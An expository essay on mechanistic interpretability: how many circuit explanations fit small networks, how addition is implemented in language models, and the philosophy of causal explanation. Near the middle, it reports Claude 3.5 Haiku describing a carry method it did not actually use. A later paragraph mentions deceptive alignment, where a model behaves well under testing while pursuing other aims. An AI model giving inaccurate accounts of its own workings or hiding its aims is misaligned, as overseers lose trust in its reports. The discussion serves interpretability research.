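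"Where-then-what" finds a circuit first and interprets it afterwards. The program ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept it if it gave the right answer every time. It then went through each circuit it kept, layer by layer, and looked for a logic gate that fitted each unit's activations. This produced 85 perfect circuits and 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

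The "what-then-where" approach starts from an algorithm and searches the network for units that could hold its variables. A placement counts as a match only if its interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the network and found matches for both. Excluding redundant variants, they found 159 ways to place the two algorithms.

In another of the paper's XOR networks, a single circuit had 24 interpretations, because what a unit computes depends on where the boundary between 0 and 1 is drawn. One unit is a NAND gate ("not both") if the boundary is at −0.003, and a NOR gate ("neither") if it is at 0.321. Its activation must therefore be high when both inputs are 0, low when both are 1, and in between otherwise. Shagrir's device has the same ambiguity. A variable with three values would describe the unit more finely than either gate.

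This circuit's output depends on two units, p and q. One interpretation is that the output is "not p", and another is that it is "q and not p". The two disagree only when p and q are both false, which never happens.

| Inputs to the network | p | q | "Not p" | "q and not p" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None (never occurs) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

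Both interpretations passed because the search covered only ordinary runs. An intervention could distinguish between them by taking p from a run where only one input is 1 and q from a run where both are. If the output were 1, "q and not p" would be wrong. The result should be interpreted with some caution, since the output unit never normally receives this combination, but it would remove some of the ambiguity.

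XOR also makes it easy to pass the tests. It has only four possible inputs, so there are just 16 combinations of base and source, and the answer is always 0 or 1. Méloux and colleagues therefore varied the task and the size of the network:

- **Larger hidden layers.** When they increased the layers from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 with what-then-where. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm.
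- **More tasks.** When they trained one network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four. Adding more gates made no significant difference.
- **Images.** They trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. They could not list the circuits in the earlier layers.

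These results don't depend on elaborate non-linear maps, so they are harder to dismiss than the theorem that some relabelling can match a network to almost any algorithm. However, they come from very small networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why.

Having several working explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. If it does matter, choosing the simplest one isn't enough, because simplicity did not narrow the choice to one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for any component it leaves out.

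### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

It is possible to ask whether two networks work in the same way without first saying what that way is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they estimate equivalence from samples:

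1. Find the components of each network that don't affect the behaviour in question.
2. Change or remove some of these components to make variants of each network. The variants should have the same interpretation as the original.
3. Take a network, one of its variants, and the other network. Measure how closely a linear map can translate between their activations, and record whether the first network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.
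4. Do the same starting from the other network, and repeat with new variants.

If the two networks work in the same way, each should be closer to its own variant in only about half of the comparisons, which gives a score of 1. The score is 0.5 if a network is closer to its own variant in three-quarters of the comparisons, and 0 if it always is.

They first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

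They then compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on the task of choosing a name. Earlier studies had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected. The largest Pythia model in the comparison matched one with 160 million parameters, so a researcher might be able to study the small model and apply the results to the large one.

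The method can also compare tasks. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. The score was 0.48 across all tokens. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar, but not for articles and prepositions.

A high score doesn't show that either network has only one correct interpretation, since both could have the same large set of correct interpretations. The method also requires information about which components are irrelevant, which here came from earlier circuit studies. Because the method compares activations using linear maps, it could give a low score to two networks that run the same algorithm but store its variables in very different ways.

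### Features that split

Researchers have also looked for one correct list of the parts from which a network builds its computation. They often use a sparse autoencoder, which is like a crosscoder for a single layer. The researcher chooses how many features it lists, and a longer list often has several narrow features in place of one broad one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have no principled way to choose between the lists.

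In 2025, Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues found that larger autoencoders do more than divide the broad features of smaller ones into narrower ones. When they moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, some could replace existing features, but others added information that the smaller list lacked, so the smaller list was incomplete. Longer lists also contained features that could be divided. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, a feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. They concluded that sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further.

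This result covers only one method, so a canonical list might still exist. Williams and colleagues question why anyone should expect one. They point out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one. A neuron's firing, for example, is a simple step in one mechanism but also has its own mechanism, which involves ion channels opening and closing. On their view, called explanatory pluralism, we should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

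### The argument for a single internal explanation

By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a trained network contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour, the "ur-explanation". This is the ideal account of what the network does on a given range of inputs, in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its steps match those of the ur-explanation.

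Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. According to Hilary Putnam, the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They apply this reasoning both to the network and to the researcher's explanation of it.

They start from the premise that networks are extraordinarily successful at predicting unseen data. A pluralist can accept this, since the XOR networks were also successful and each still allowed many explanations.

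They then claim that this success would be a miracle unless the network's representations and computations corresponded, at least roughly, to things and laws in the world. The pluralist can reply that a network may correspond to the world at several levels, just as a description of organs and a description of cells can both be true of the same animal. Correspondence to the world also doesn't determine the algorithm, because GPT-2 and Pythia models can predict the right name using different circuits.

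Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the network really does contain representations and an ur-explanation, because we should prefer an ordinary reason for success to a miracle. This inference suggests there is at least one good explanation, but it doesn't show that there is only one. Méloux and colleagues give an example from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics make identical predictions but posit different underlying entities.

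The argument next supposes that a researcher's explanation successfully predicts the activations in every layer, and that these activations are genuine representations. To be representations, they must carry information about some property, the network must use that information, and an intervention must be able to make the network get the property wrong. The pluralist will ask how successful the predictions have to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals, including how much precision the interpreter needs. If precision were all that mattered, the best explanation would be the full trace, which they reject because it is neither short nor illuminating. If an explanation must also be short, the interpreter has to decide how much precision to give up, and the right amount depends on the purpose.

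The last premise is that it would be a miracle if explanations that pass such tests routinely failed to match the ur-explanation. The XOR experiments are the most direct evidence against this, because thousands of incompatible explanations passed and at most one of them can match a unique ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer that predicting every layer's activations is a much harder test than finding logic gates that fit four inputs. This is a good answer, but it needs evidence that the harder test leaves only one short explanation.

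Uniqueness appears in the conclusion but in none of these premises. The conclusion is still true in a weak sense, because every abstraction map starts from the network's states, so every description is either coarser than the full computation or equivalent to it. But researchers who look for "the" algorithm want a single short description that is better than all others of its kind, and the argument doesn't establish that one exists.

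Pluralism explains why people with different purposes may want different descriptions, but it doesn't explain why Méloux and colleagues found conflicting descriptions when they kept the purpose fixed. "The output ignores q" and "the output depends on q" can't both be true of the same unit, whatever their purpose.

The most useful evidence would therefore come from harder tests of rival descriptions that share a purpose and level of detail. Networks that learned more gates had fewer explanations, which suggests that richer behaviour rules some out, but larger networks had more. Evidence that different networks use different algorithms is less relevant, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim only that each network has a single ur-explanation. If the descriptions that survive harder tests are coarser versions of one short description, as the NAND and NOR readings are of a three-valued variable,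 Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view will look much stronger. If equally short descriptions still assign different roles to the network's parts and no intervention can separate them, researchers will have to choose between them on some basis other than the network.

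## One computation at several levels: addition in language models

Addition is one of the few abilities of language models that researchers have described at nearly every level, from the input–output function down to single neurons. The accounts look very different. Some of them describe different models, so two accounts that disagree may each be correct for the model they describe.

Most of the experiments use numbers that the model reads and writes as single tokens. The model then has to produce the whole answer at once, without writing out any steps.

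### The function and its failures

The coarsest account is that the model takes a and b and outputs a + b, with no description of the steps in between. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested this on three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, using all 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B was right on 98.0% of the pairs, GPT-J on 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B on 77.2%. All three did worse on larger numbers.

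When GPT-J gave a wrong number, the number was exactly 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 27.9%. The description "it adds" predicts none of these errors. A correct functional description of GPT-J would have to list them, but it would not explain why they occur.

GPT-J's addition errors don't seem to come from forgetting to carry. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by the school method and forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, which is 10 too low. If GPT-J made this mistake, answers that are 10 too low should be especially common when the last digits add up to ten or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant sign of this.

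### A rough sum and a last digit

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used an attribution graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two paths that run in parallel:

- **The rough path.** Some features respond to numbers of about the right size. They activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates one for "the sum is near 92".
- **The last-digit path.** Other features respond to numbers that end in 6 or in 9. They activate a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which activates one for "the sum ends in 5".

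Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The rough path rounds the numbers, and the last-digit path groups all numbers with the same last digit, so neither path alone determines the answer. The account also includes only the most influential features, with similar ones grouped by hand.

The features in the middle of each path work like entries in a lookup table. The network needs them because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. A feature's input is one contribution from each number plus a constant, and the feature is active if this total is positive. Suppose a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for these two problems add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since the same four contributions appear in both pairs. At least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must therefore activate the feature too, although neither equals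 5.

The researchers tested the paths by setting features to the negative of their usual values. Negating the "ends in 6" feature shut down the last-digit path and left the rough path mostly intact, as the account predicts. The answer became 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. Negating the "ends in 9" feature gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The account therefore predicts which path an intervention will affect better than it predicts the exact answer. The 98 also needs some explanation, because the nearest number to 92 that ends in 8 is 88. The researchers attribute the 9 in the tens place to other features that carry information about size.

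The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside ordinary sums. In one citation, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared, which was 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

The account predicts that some wrong answers will be off by exactly 10. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so a rough estimate that is off by less than 5 still picks out the right one, but a slightly worse estimate picks out the next one up or down. GPT-J makes errors of this kind, but confirming the prediction for Claude would require a study of Claude's own mistakes. The account does not explain how the model recognises that a citation or a table calls for addition.

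### Claude's explanation of its own method

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, the researchers asked how it got that answer. The model described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But the graph for its answer of 95 contained the same features as the graph for the plain problem, so the model had not used the method it described.

The school method also gives the right answers, so testing the explanation requires an intervention. Suppose we make the last-digit path behave as if the numbers ended in 0 and 1, and leave the rough path alone. The school method would then have nothing to carry and would give 81, while the two paths would give the number near 92 that ends in 1, which is 91. The experiment with "ends in 6" already suggests the two paths are right, because in the school method the tens depend on the last digits through the carry, yet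 the rough path barely changed when the last-digit path shut down.

Anthropic's researchers point out that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while the circuits that add develop because they help it predict the right number. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) notes that such explanations are often plausible even when they are unrelated to the computation, and examines whether models can learn to describe their internal mechanisms accurately.

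When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the answer can depend on that reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests this with 100 addition problems and two versions of a model from different stages of training. The earlier version was right 19% of the time when it had to answer after two-thirds of its written reasoning, and 89% of the time after all of it. The written reasoning therefore affects the answer, but 90 of the 100 complete texts end with the correct answer, so the model may just be copying it.

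### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the way models store numbers. If we record GPT-J's state for every number from 0 to 99, the states lie close to a curve that combines a straight line with four circles. The number's position along the line grows with its size. On a circle with period T, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × a/T, so numbers that differ by T share the same position. The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix. In symbols, the state is approximately a fixed matrix C multiplied by the nine values

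a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

They propose that the model adds by rotation. This method has the name "Clock", after a similar method in small networks that learned modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles add up as follows:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | What the total shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
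| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum is 95 or 195 |

The position along the line can distinguish 95 from 195.

In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn it into a score for each possible answer.

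This description relabels the state with a linear map and selects nine of its 4,096 dimensions. It also rounds each state to the helix, because the real states lie only near it. To measure what the simplification loses, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number, inserted a state for the right one, and recorded how much the score of the right answer rose. At the best layer, the real state raised the score by 8.34 and the helix version raised it by 7.21, about 86% as much. Using the nine directions in which the states vary most raised it by 6.13, and using a polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no real effect, so the flexibility of the shape alone doesn't explain the result. Removing the helix's dimensions from the state hurt performance roughly as much as removing the whole state.

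Twenty of GPT-J's 448 attention heads accounted for 83.9% of the heads' combined effect on addition. With about 1% of the neurons running and the rest fixed at their averages, the model solved 80% of the problems. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with fitted combinations of lines and waves preserved roughly 75% of the performance. These percentages measure different things, so we can't combine them into one score for the whole explanation.

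The account also offers a reason for using circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations almost perfectly, but adding numbers along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. Neighbouring numbers are close together on a line, so a little noise makes them hard to tell apart, whereas they are 36° apart on the circle with period 10.

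The errors of 10 also fit this picture. The strongest pattern in GPT-J's scores for possible answers usually repeats every 10, so answers 10 above or below the right one also score highly. The scores also tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which explains why answers are more often too low than too high. But the helix doesn't predict which problems the model will get wrong.

The main gap in this explanation is the middle step. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the neurons use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they couldn't isolate this calculation. Finding numbers stored on circles isn't enough to show that a model uses these identities, because other researchers found small networks that also store numbers on circles but use a different method, called "Pizza". The helix also did worse than the nine general directions on three other tasks, including multiplication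 by 1.5. The helix for a + b had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in an overlapping set of models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) and reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they argue that many neurons each respond to a simple numerical pattern and slightly raise the scores of the answers that fit it. On this account, the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. If other neurons raise the scores of answers with the right last digit or remainder, the correct answer, 158, gets the highest score.

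Nikankin and colleagues first selected a circuit that preserved 96% of Llama3-8B's performance, averaged over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In each later layer, the circuit needed only about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer's total. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation.

The researchers then defined types of pattern, such as "the first number is even" or "the result lies in a certain range". They assigned a neuron to a type if the overlap between the problems that most activated it and the problems the type should cover exceeded 60%. This classified 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation. Because the threshold was only 60%, the figure shows how often a neuron roughly fits a category people find natural. It doesn't measure how much of the neuron's behaviour the category explains.

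Ablations test the categories more directly. When the researchers switched off all neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that type should help with fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. For most types, accuracy on other problems fell less. The model could still solve some of the affected problems, partly because it uses several types of neuron for each one. In a second test, the researchers used the numbers in each problem and its correct result to choose which neurons to switch off. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons of unrelated types. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

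The account explains natural errors less well. Problems the model got wrong had, on average, more neurons whose heuristics applied than problems it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had first suspected that the model fails when too few heuristics apply. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly lower on the problems it got wrong. The model therefore seems to fail when that contribution is too small, but this doesn't explain why it is smaller on some problems than on others.

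### How neurons and circles fit together

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) connect the neurons with the circles in Llama-3.1-8B. They study ordinary addition and questions such as "what month is six months after August?"

The model stores months in a circle, so it may answer by moving six places around that circle. It may instead number the months, add 8 and 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

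Using distributed alignment search, Feucht and colleagues found that the model combines its two inputs at layer 18. When they copied the result from the August question into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to output 14. Across the month questions, such copying produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never produced a month. Results copied from two questions with the answer March produced different numbers when their sums were 3 and 15. In the other direction, copying the result of 6 + 8 into a month question made the model answer "February". The model therefore adds first and then converts the sum to a month.

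This algorithm also explains some of the model's errors. Llama-3.1-8B often gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong. When the researchers copied the state from such failures into an addition problem, the correct sum (30 in this example) appeared in 63% of cases. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. How the conversion works remains unknown.

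The addition at layer 18 depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%, mostly because of errors on problems with two large numbers. The 28 neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period.

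A single neuron in one of these groups looks much like a heuristic. In the questions about hours, one neuron with period 5 multiplies two signals. The first responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The neuron adds a small arrow to the circle with period 5, and the group's arrows add up to one that points at the remainder of the sum. This partly fills the gap in the helix account. Two neurons do the same for odd and even, and without them the model shifts some probability to neighbouring answers.

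Setting the circles to a chosen sum also changed the model's answers in all the tasks, but only when the researchers made the signal ten times stronger than usual. They take this as a sign that the circles alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

### Models that work digit by digit

Some models split numbers into smaller tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B reads every digit separately and so needs extra steps to combine them. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) studies the smaller Gemma 2 2B on sums of three-digit numbers and finds that the representations of individual digits become easier to separate in deeper layers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate circuits for each digit position and confirms their role with interventions.

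A circuit for the tens still needs a way to account for the last digits, such as a variable for the carry. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* looks for a carry variable with two kinds of intervention on the activations, and neither supports a simple account of the carry. The model may still have information about the carry, since the interventions may have targeted the wrong place.

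The way a model splits numbers into tokens can determine whether circles appear. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes models that learn addition from scratch. If the answer takes several tokens, the model has to compute each one as a sum modulo 1,000, and circles develop. If the answer fits in one token, several strategies work, and the optimiser affects which representations the model learns.

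### Which accounts are compatible

| Account | Operations | Interventions it predicts | Errors it predicts | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It adds" | Dropping all steps | None inside the model | None | The method and every error |
| School method (Claude's own explanation) | None; Claude wrote it when asked | Not the independence of the rough path | Lost carries, which don't explain GPT-J's errors | Why the rough path survives changes to the last digits |
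| Rough sum and last digit (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Selecting, grouping, rounding | Which path a change affects, and some exact answers | Answers off by 10 | How the model recognises that it should add |
| Helix (mainly GPT-J) | Relabelling, selecting, rounding | The effect of inserting or removing a number | Answers off by 10, with help from the output scores | How neurons produce the helix for the sum |
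| Heuristics (mainly Llama3-8B) | Selecting, grouping | Which problems suffer when certain neurons stop working | Failures when support for the right answer is weak | Why support is weak on particular problems |
| Groups of neurons by period (Llama-3.1-8B) | Relabelling, selecting, grouping | Moving a sum from one task to another | Correct sums with the wrong month | The conversion from sum to month |

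The two paths and the helix are compatible, but the helix is the more detailed description. Its circle with period 10 gives the last digit, while the line and the circle with period 100 give the approximate size. Anthropic's researchers see the two paths as versions of the Clock method, one more precise than the other. But Claude also has features for sums that begin with a particular digit, which circles don't describe well. So even if Claude stores numbers on a helix, the helix doesn't fully explain how it adds.

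Heuristics and circles are also compatible as descriptions of single neurons. A neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 5 follows a wave with period 10, and one that responds to a range of sums can follow a much longer wave. The two accounts disagree about how the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of rules, although some of their neurons pass information to later layers rather than supporting an answer directly. Kantamneni and Tegmark claim that the model first constructs a representation of the sum and then uses it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the swaps between months and addition favour an intermediate sum, because a loose collection of rules for addition problems gives no reason to expect that a sum could be moved into a question about months. In GPT-J, inserting the helix for a + b restores much of the right answer's score, which is evidence for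 an intermediate sum, but no comparable swap between tasks supports it yet.

Two accounts directly contradict the evidence. Claude's explanation conflicts with the graph and the interventions on the same model, and the hypothesis that Llama-3.1-8B moves around a circle of twelve months conflicts with the swaps that produced 14.

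## When a functional description still says how the output was reached

The description "it adds" fits most of the models in the previous section about equally well and leaves out all of their steps. But the detailed accounts of addition also consist largely of functional claims, such as "this neuron responds when the sum ends in 5". A functional description can show how a network reached its output if it describes one part of the network rather than the whole.

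The functional role of an internal part is what it receives from the rest of the network and what it contributes to it. For example, in the small network that finds the larger of two numbers, y₁ and y₂ together supply the gap between them, which the output unit adds to the sum. Unlike the network's input–output function, this description predicts what happens if someone changes the gap.

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, gives an example with two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The coarser version repeatedly replaces a pair with the smaller number and the remainder from dividing the larger by the smaller:

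(48, 18) → (18, 12) → (12, 6) → (6, 0)

The answer is 6. The finer version finds each remainder by repeated subtraction, so it goes from 48 to 30 to 12 before it reaches the second pair. Every program that follows the finer version also follows the coarser one, but a program that finds remainders by long division follows only the coarser one.

"Take the remainder" is a purely functional description of one step. It gives no method for finding remainders, but it helps explain how the program arrived at 6 because it specifies what each step passes to the next. If we changed the 12 in the second pair to 9, we could predict that the program would return 9.

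### Behavioural and explanatory faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its steps match the model's internal steps. They measure explanatory faithfulness by comparing the explanation's values for each layer with the model's activations in that layer, over a chosen range of inputs.

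Suppose two programs add whole numbers from 0 to 99. One looks up each answer in a table with 10,000 entries. The other, an adder, uses the school method. Their outputs are identical, so the school method is behaviourally faithful to both programs, but it is explanatorily faithful only to the adder. The programs differ as soon as someone changes them or gives them larger numbers:

| Change | Lookup table | Adder |
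|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the stored answer to 36 + 59 | One answer changes | There is no stored answer |
| Fix the carry at 0 | There is no carry | 4,500 of the 10,000 answers become 10 too low |
| Enter 136 + 59 | No answer | 195, if the program repeats its steps for every digit |

The layer-by-layer measure has a gap, however. Suppose someone adds columns to the table that record the adder's carry and other intermediate values for every pair of numbers. The extended table matches the adder's internal values perfectly, but it doesn't show that the carry affects the tens digit, because it has no entry for a run in which someone has changed the carry. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could exclude the table on other grounds, since they also require a continuous causal chain from input to output, but testing for that chain requires interventions.

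Sorting methods show the same difference. Merge sort splits a list into two halves, sorts each half, and merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. If every other number goes into the same half, (4, 2, 3, 1) becomes:

(4, 3) and (2, 1) → (3, 4) and (1, 2) → (1, 2, 3, 4)

Bubble sort, which swaps neighbours in repeated passes, returns the same list. But if someone reverses (3, 4) just before the merge, merge sort returns (1, 2, 4, 3), because merging works only on halves that are already in order. If someone swaps two numbers between passes of bubble sort, later passes put them back in order, as long as the program runs until a pass makes no swaps. Someone who knew only that both programs sort the list couldn't predict either result.

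In merge sort, the step "sort each half" is itself a functional description of one part of the algorithm. Seiller points out that any method of sorting the halves will do. A merge sort could even use bubble sort for them, and the account of splitting and merging would still be correct.

Trained networks with the same behaviour can also differ inside. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence had contained an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 were right every time. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried this information, using interchange interventions that had to succeed more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. In the task of choosing a name, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer, while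 five models with the same architecture but a different training recipe each needed two. (The 26-head circuit described earlier is much larger because it was meant to include everything that helps to produce the answer.)

He and colleagues also constructed a recurrent network and a simple chain of units that give the same outputs with the same probabilities after a fixed delay. Experiments that only set the input and read the output at that delay can't distinguish the two, however many are run. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

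### Citing only what made a difference

Stephen Yablo argued in *Mental Causation* (1992) that a more detailed explanation is not always better. On his view, a cause should be "proportional" to its effect, which means that it should include what made the difference and no more. For Yablo's bird, which pecks at anything red, "the target was red" is proportional. "The target was crimson" includes too much, and "the target was coloured" includes too little, because the bird ignores blue.

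James Woodward restated this idea in terms of interventions. A well-chosen variable should take different values when, and only when, the effect would differ. Woodward later added a condition called conditional irrelevance, which requires that changing the finer details has no further influence on the effect once the coarse variable is fixed. This is close to the test for a safe grouping, which the gap in the small network passes.

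Michael Strevens turned the idea into a procedure in *Depth* (2008). We start with a detailed causal model that implies the event, then remove details or make them less specific as long as the model still implies it. Suppose we want to explain why the small network's output on (3, 5) is above 4. The gap is 2 and the sum is 8, but we only need to say that they add up to more than 8.

The main objection is that this procedure has no stopping point. Suppose the bird also pecks whenever someone tickles it. The cause that best fits its pecking is then "the target is red or someone tickles the bird", which combines two unrelated causes. We could go further and say that the bird pecked because something happened that makes it peck. Laura Franklin-Hall argued in 2016 that Woodward's account leads to nearly empty explanations like this one. We had the same problem when we looked for the coarsest safe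 grouping of a network's entire hidden state, which grouped states only by the answer they lead to.

Strevens addresses this by requiring that a model be cohesive, so that it doesn't combine causes that work in different ways. This is a reasonable limit on abstraction, but we can't tell whether two causes work in the same way without knowing something about the mechanism.

Another objection is that "the bird pecked because the target was crimson" is true, even if it misleads a listener. If so, proportionality is good advice about communication rather than a fact about causes. The objection matters less here, because both sides can agree to leave the exact shade out of the explanation.

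Neither side has shown that an explanation can leave out the whole process. "The target was red" identifies what mattered about the target, but not what happened in the bird. One bird might have a general detector for red, while another has memorised many shades separately. Both peck at the crimson target because it is red, but they may react differently to a shade neither has seen. Proportionality therefore supports grouping values, but it gives little support for replacing a mechanism with its input–output function.

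### Questions that a function can't answer

The argument for describing the mechanism starts from another of Woodward's ideas, developed in *Making Things Happen* (2003), that an explanation should show how things would have been different under other conditions:

1. Explanations answer what-if questions.
2. An input–output function answers such questions only about changes to the input.
3. People who want to explain a network also want to know what would happen if its internals changed, and how it will treat inputs that nobody has tested.
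4. Answering these questions requires a description of the mechanism.

The opening premise fits only causal explanations, so the argument is limited to them. These are the explanations that show how a network reached its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also mention explanations that appeal to a purpose, such as that the heart exists to pump blood, and others that appeal to general laws. Marr's account of why a cash register adds is also about purpose.

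The argument is strong for cases where the internals are changed. The lookup table and the adder compute the same function but respond differently to damage, so knowing the function isn't enough to predict how each will respond.

A network's true input–output function covers every input, but testing reveals it only for the inputs someone has tried. Ten thousand correct sums don't show whether a program can add 136 and 59, since both the table and the adder pass that test. Knowing that the adder repeats the same steps for every digit gives a good reason to expect the right answer. But a description of the mechanism can also fail on new inputs, as the simplified transformers did on unfamiliar code.

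The difference matters most when the tests may be unrepresentative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that safety methods based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training or testing while pursuing other aims. The paper includes red-teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful outputs, among these methods. Such a model could pass every test, and looking inside it might provide evidence that is missing from the test results.

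### A simple program with a guarantee

Erik Jenner, who proposed the commuting condition for computations, also asked why we should want to know how a network works if we already had a short Python program guaranteed to closely match its outputs. The program would be extremely useful even if it used a completely different algorithm.

Jenner hypothesised that, for complicated computations, the most practical way to approximate the outputs reliably may be to approximate the internal structure. He admitted that he had little support for this beyond its plausibility and a few examples. He also restricted the hypothesis to approximations that must hold for many kinds of input. For a narrow range of inputs, we could train a smaller model to imitate the network, although we would have no guarantee that the two would generalise the same way.

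Jenner also conjectured that a short proof that two circuits have the same input–output function should work by showing that the circuits have a similar structure. He would not have been surprised if this turned out to be false, and the sorting methods suggest how it could fail. We can prove separately that bubble sort and merge sort each return the numbers in order. Since a list of numbers has only one sorted version, the two programs must give the same output. This proof is short and doesn't depend on any similarity between their steps.

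The proof still has to account for how each program works. This supports a weaker version of Jenner's hypothesis, in which someone may have to understand the network's mechanism to obtain the guarantee, but the simple program doesn't have to copy it. The compact proofs described earlier also support this version, because those that used more of the networks' structure gave better guarantees for their length.

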